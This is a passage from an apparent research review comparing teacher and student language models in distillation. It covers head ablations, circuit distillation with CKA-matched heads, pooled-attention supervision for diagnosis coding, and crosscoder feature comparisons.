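In Llama, only MLPs 0 and 1 reach that cut-off. On SimpleQA, the counts at the lower cut-off of 10% were closer, with about 10 components in the student and 7 in the teacher. But an average over 200 unrelated questions hides specialised components. For example, a component that helped the model recall only prize-winners would hardly change the average.

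These results show how much each component matters but not what it does. S-L15-H22 could be a successor head or something else, and calculating its successor score would be an easy way to check. Finding its counterpart in the teacher should also be easy. The developers kept whole layers, so this head started as a copy of head 22 in one of Llama's layers, and a researcher who knew which layers they kept would know where to look.

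A partial diagram of the student is also practical. If each head's query, key and value inputs are treated separately, there are only 75 possible edges among the eight components, the embeddings and the final output. Testing them all on 100 prompts would take 7,500 runs and would show, for example, whether S-L13-H27 affects where S-L15-H22 attends.

The same shortcut wouldn't work for the teacher. Llama must use attention heads to bring information about the numerals to the final position, yet none of its 1,024 heads reaches the 20% cut-off. Several heads probably each do part of this or can replace one another, so removing one at a time misses them all. Single ablations are therefore least informative for the model with the most backups, usually the teacher in these comparisons.

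### Training a student to match particular heads

*Circuit Distillation*, by Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, starts from a known circuit in the teacher and trains the student to imitate it. The teacher is a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the students have 1 billion and 3 billion. One task is tracking objects in seven boxes, which Prakash and colleagues also used. The other is answering questions about what a character in a story believes when the character may not have seen everything that happened.

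To pair the heads, the researchers ablate each one and measure how well its model then performs. Let $P_s$ be the student's normal performance, $P_s(h_s)$ its performance without head $h_s$, and $P_t(h_t)$ the teacher's performance without head $h_t$. Each student head gets the teacher head with the smallest value of

$$d(h_s, h_t) = \big|\,(P_s - P_s(h_s)) - (P_s - P_t(h_t))\,\big|$$

The second bracket measures the teacher's loss from the student's normal performance, not from the teacher's own. As a result $P_s$ cancels, leaving

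$$d(h_s, h_t) = \big|\,P_t(h_t) - P_s(h_s)\,\big|$$

This rule matches heads by the performance left after removal, so it can pair heads that matter unequally to their own models. On the box task, the larger student's accuracy is 0.72 and the teacher's is 0.85. If performance means accuracy, a student head whose removal lowers accuracy by 0.02 leaves the student at 0.70. Its ideal partner is a teacher head whose removal also leaves 0.70, a loss of 0.15. If no single ablation took the teacher below 0.75, every student head whose removal left at most 0.72 would be paired with the teacher's most important head.

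The training loss combines the ordinary loss on the teacher's answers with a penalty for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{c}\big(1 - \text{CKA}(K_s^{(c)}, K_t^{(c)})\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

For each head pair $c$, CKA compares two tables of similarities between the prompts in a batch, $K_s^{(c)}$ for the student head and $K_t^{(c)}$ for the teacher head. Both tables use activations from the final token, before the output matrix mixes the heads. Training changes only the heads in the student's circuit, about 11–15% of the total.

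The accuracies for the 3-billion-parameter student were:

| Training | Boxes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Whole student, on the teacher's answers | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Whole student, on the teacher's probabilities | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Circuit heads only, on the teacher's answers | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| The same, plus CKA with random pairs of heads | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| The same, plus CKA between whole layers | 0.79 | 0.63 |
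| The same, plus CKA with matched heads | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| (Teacher) | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Matching heads closed about three quarters of the gap to the teacher on the boxes task and two fifths on the beliefs task. The improvement over training on answers alone was statistically significant for both students on both tasks. Matching heads also beat matching whole layers, although the difference was not statistically significant for the larger student on the beliefs task (p = 0.19).

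Training the student with randomly paired heads leaves it worse than no training, so the choice of pairs matters. But it isn't clear whether the random partners all came from the student's circuit. If some came from outside it, the control changed which heads were trained as well as how they were paired. Shuffling the pairs within the same two circuits would separate these effects.

Success in training also doesn't show that the paired heads did the same job beforehand. Wadhwa and colleagues used path patching to measure how much each head in 34 pairs affected the answer in the 1-billion-parameter student and its teacher. Before training, the rank correlation between the two sets of effects was only 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few pairs. After training, it was 0.55 with the CKA term and 0.27 without it. The average CKA between paired heads started at 0.37 and rose to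 0.71 with the term, but only to 0.41 without it. Training therefore produced most of the match, and the pairing rule would be a poor way to identify which heads in an existing student correspond to the teacher's.

The results without the CKA term are useful for studying ordinary distillation. Training on the teacher's answers raised the smaller student's accuracy on boxes from 0.68 to 0.73 but hardly changed how similar its heads were to their partners. This is direct evidence that a student can behave more like its teacher without its heads becoming much more like the teacher's.

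The method needs a known teacher circuit and a student that can already do the task a little. It also compares heads only by what they carry at the final token, so two heads could match perfectly while receiving their information from different places. Separate query, key and value edges could reveal that difference.

### Pooling attention over heads and text

Pairing heads one-to-one is even harder when the models come from different families. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) instead compares the combined attention of a group of heads in each model. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, reads a hospital discharge summary and chooses diagnosis codes from a long list. One student, Qwen3-4B, is from the same family, while the other, SmolLM3-3B, is from a different family and splits text into different tokens.

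A code such as N18.9 takes several tokens to write, and each token is a separate decision. Saha Roy ablates heads at these tokens and measures the change in the model's preference for the token it wrote. Some heads matter everywhere, so Saha Roy also ablates heads where nothing is being decided and subtracts that general effect to rank the heads for each kind of decision. With all 5,651 codes in the prompt, the top 8 of the teacher's 1,600 heads account for much of the choice of a code's first letter. Ablating them removes 62% of the model's preference for the letter, and copying their outputs into a run on another patient's summary restores 67% of it. Random sets of eight heads have almost no effect.

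For distillation, each model's top 40 heads form a pool. Let $\alpha_{q,j}^{h}$ be the attention that head $h$ pays from decision token $q$ to token $j$. The pooled attention to a stretch of text $b$ is

$$\bar\alpha_{q,b} = \sum_h w_h \sum_{j \in b} \alpha_{q,j}^{h}$$

The weights $w_h$ sum to one and are larger for heads that affect the decision more. A stretch can be one line of the code list, a window of 32 words in the summary, or a sentence of the model's reasoning. These stretches are the same for both models, even if the models tokenize the text differently.

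The student trains on the teacher's written reasoning, as in ordinary chain-of-thought distillation, and on an extra loss at each decision token:

$$\ell_q = D_{KL}\big(\bar\alpha_q^{T}\,\|\,\bar\alpha_q^{S}\big) + \big(m_q^S c_q^S - m_q^T c_q^T\big)^2$$

$T$ and $S$ stand for teacher and student. The first term rewards the student for attending to the same text as the teacher. In the second term, $m_q$ is the pooled attention to the text most relevant to the decision, and $c_q$ is the share of the model's preference that the pooled heads contribute directly.

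Pooling hides how attention is divided among the heads. Suppose each pool has two heads with equal weights. In the teacher, one head gives a line of the code list 0.6 of its attention and the other gives it none. In the student, both heads give it 0.3. The pooled attention is 0.3 in both models, so the attention term does not distinguish one specialised head from two general ones.

Saha Roy tested the trained students by finding their top 40 heads again and copying those heads' outputs into a run on a different summary. The table gives the share of the original decision that this restored in SmolLM3-3B, for choices between a code and a similar one mentioned earlier:

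| Training of SmolLM3-3B | Share restored |
|---|---|
| None | 0.416 |
| Teacher's reasoning only | 0.476 |
| Reasoning and pooled attention | 0.771 |
| With unselected teacher heads in the target | 0.407–0.464 |
| With random positions instead of decision tokens | 0.304 |
| With 40 random student heads in the pool | 0.585 |
| With the 40 student heads most opposed to the decision | 0.835–0.841 |

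The gain depends on using the right teacher heads at the right tokens. But supervising the student heads that most opposed the decision before training worked at least as well as supervising those that supported it. In that experiment, at most one of the 40 supervised heads was among the student's top 40 afterwards. So we can't tell from a student's success which of its heads took over from which teacher head, and Saha Roy doesn't claim that the student copied the teacher's algorithm.

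For Qwen3-4B, which already restored a share of 0.788 without training, the pooled loss raised the share only from 0.839 to 0.872. Neither student became detectably better at choosing codes than one trained on the reasoning alone at the same numerical precision. In two other experiments, on question answering and programming, the method showed no advantage in the share restored.

A student can also attend to the right text without using it. In 260 of 264 discharge summaries where human coders had marked their evidence, heads in students trained with the pooled loss attended to that evidence more strongly than heads in ordinary students. Yet deleting the evidence weakened these students' decisions little or no more than it weakened those of ordinary students. A circuit diagram would at least separate the edges that affect where a head attends from those that supply what it copies.

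### Comparing learned features

Crosscoders compare what the models represent instead of which heads they use. A crosscoder is a small network that breaks down the activations of several models into one shared list of features, only a few of which are active on any token. For models A and B, with activations $a^{(A)}$ and $a^{(B)}$ on the same token, it computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i=A,B} W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)} a^{(i)} + b\Big), \qquad \hat a^{(i)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)} f + b^{(i)}$$

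Here $f$ holds the strength of each feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training makes each reconstruction $\hat a^{(i)}$ as close as possible to the real activation while keeping $f$ sparse. Each model has its own decoder, so a feature can point in a different direction in each model, and the models don't have to share coordinates.

The length of a feature's decoder vector shows how strongly the feature contributes to each model. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the two vectors for one feature, model B's share is

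$$\frac{\lVert d_B \rVert_1}{\lVert d_A \rVert_1 + \lVert d_B \rVert_1}$$

A share of 0.5 means the models use the feature equally, and a share near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to B.

*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) used crosscoders to compare Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters before and after training on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features and used activations from halfway through the network. Most features were shared, but those most specific to the distilled models included one for self-correction, often active at the word "wait", and one for checking a calculation. Adding a single feature's vector to the activations could make a distilled model reason at great length about "What is 5-1?". Adding a different feature's vector made it reach its conclusion sooner.

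They also removed features with a share above 0.5 that were active at words such as "wait" and "therefore". The logits of those words fell sharply in the distilled models and barely changed in the base models. Some of that contrast follows from how they chose the features. A share above 0.5 means the decoder vector is longer in the distilled model, so removing the feature takes more away from that model.

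This study compares the student with its own earlier state and doesn't use activations from the teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Haskins and Adams cite it as evidence that a student can match its teacher's predictions with different mechanisms, but it can't establish that. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison, between a distilled Llama model and its base.

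In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) did include the teacher, training each crosscoder on three models together: the student before distillation, the student after it, and the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores every token. The student was the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that Baek and Tegmark had studied, and it had a different teacher in each of three experiments.

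A crosscoder gives each feature one strength per token for all the models together, so it doesn't show which model made the feature active. To find out, the researchers put one version of the student into both student inputs and left the teacher's input unchanged. Let $W_B$ and $W_O$ be the encoders for the student before and after distillation. Switching the student's activation from $h_B$ to $h_O$ then changes the features' inputs by

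$$(W_B + W_O)(h_O - h_B)$$

The researchers first rescale both activations to the same average length. The teacher's part cancels, so features start or stop being active only because the student changed.

Distillation added no features to the student. In the three experiments, 98.2% to 99.6% of the student's frequently used features changed how often they were active by less than 20%. Two of the teachers had 42 and 30 features, respectively, that were mainly their own, and the student's share of these was 0.19 both before and after distillation. Distillation changed how often the student used features it already had in common with the teacher. With one teacher, the student's feature for "wait" became active 35% less often, close to the teacher's rate, which was 34% below the original student's.

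It is unsurprising that the student shares nearly all its features with that teacher, because the teacher was a further-trained copy of the student, and the student had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. A student that begins with random weights would have to learn many more features.

The result also seems to conflict with the new features that Baek and Tegmark found, but their models had learned from text that another model wrote. Such training may add features where on-policy distillation does not. Their crosscoder also used a sparsity penalty that can make shared features look specific to one model, according to earlier work that Yu and colleagues cite. Training both kinds of student from one base model and analysing them with the same crosscoder would help to resolve the conflict.

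Crosscoders can also handle models with different architectures. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations matched by token. Neither model is the other's student, but the same method could compare a teacher and student that share no weights.

These crosscoders each describe a single layer. They can show that both models represent "wait", but not which heads produce that feature or whether later heads use it in their queries, keys or values. An attribution graph shows some of these connections by treating features as nodes and estimating how much each contributes to later ones. Comparing a teacher's graph with a student's would require matching features at many layers, and the researcher would still have to decide which layers to match.
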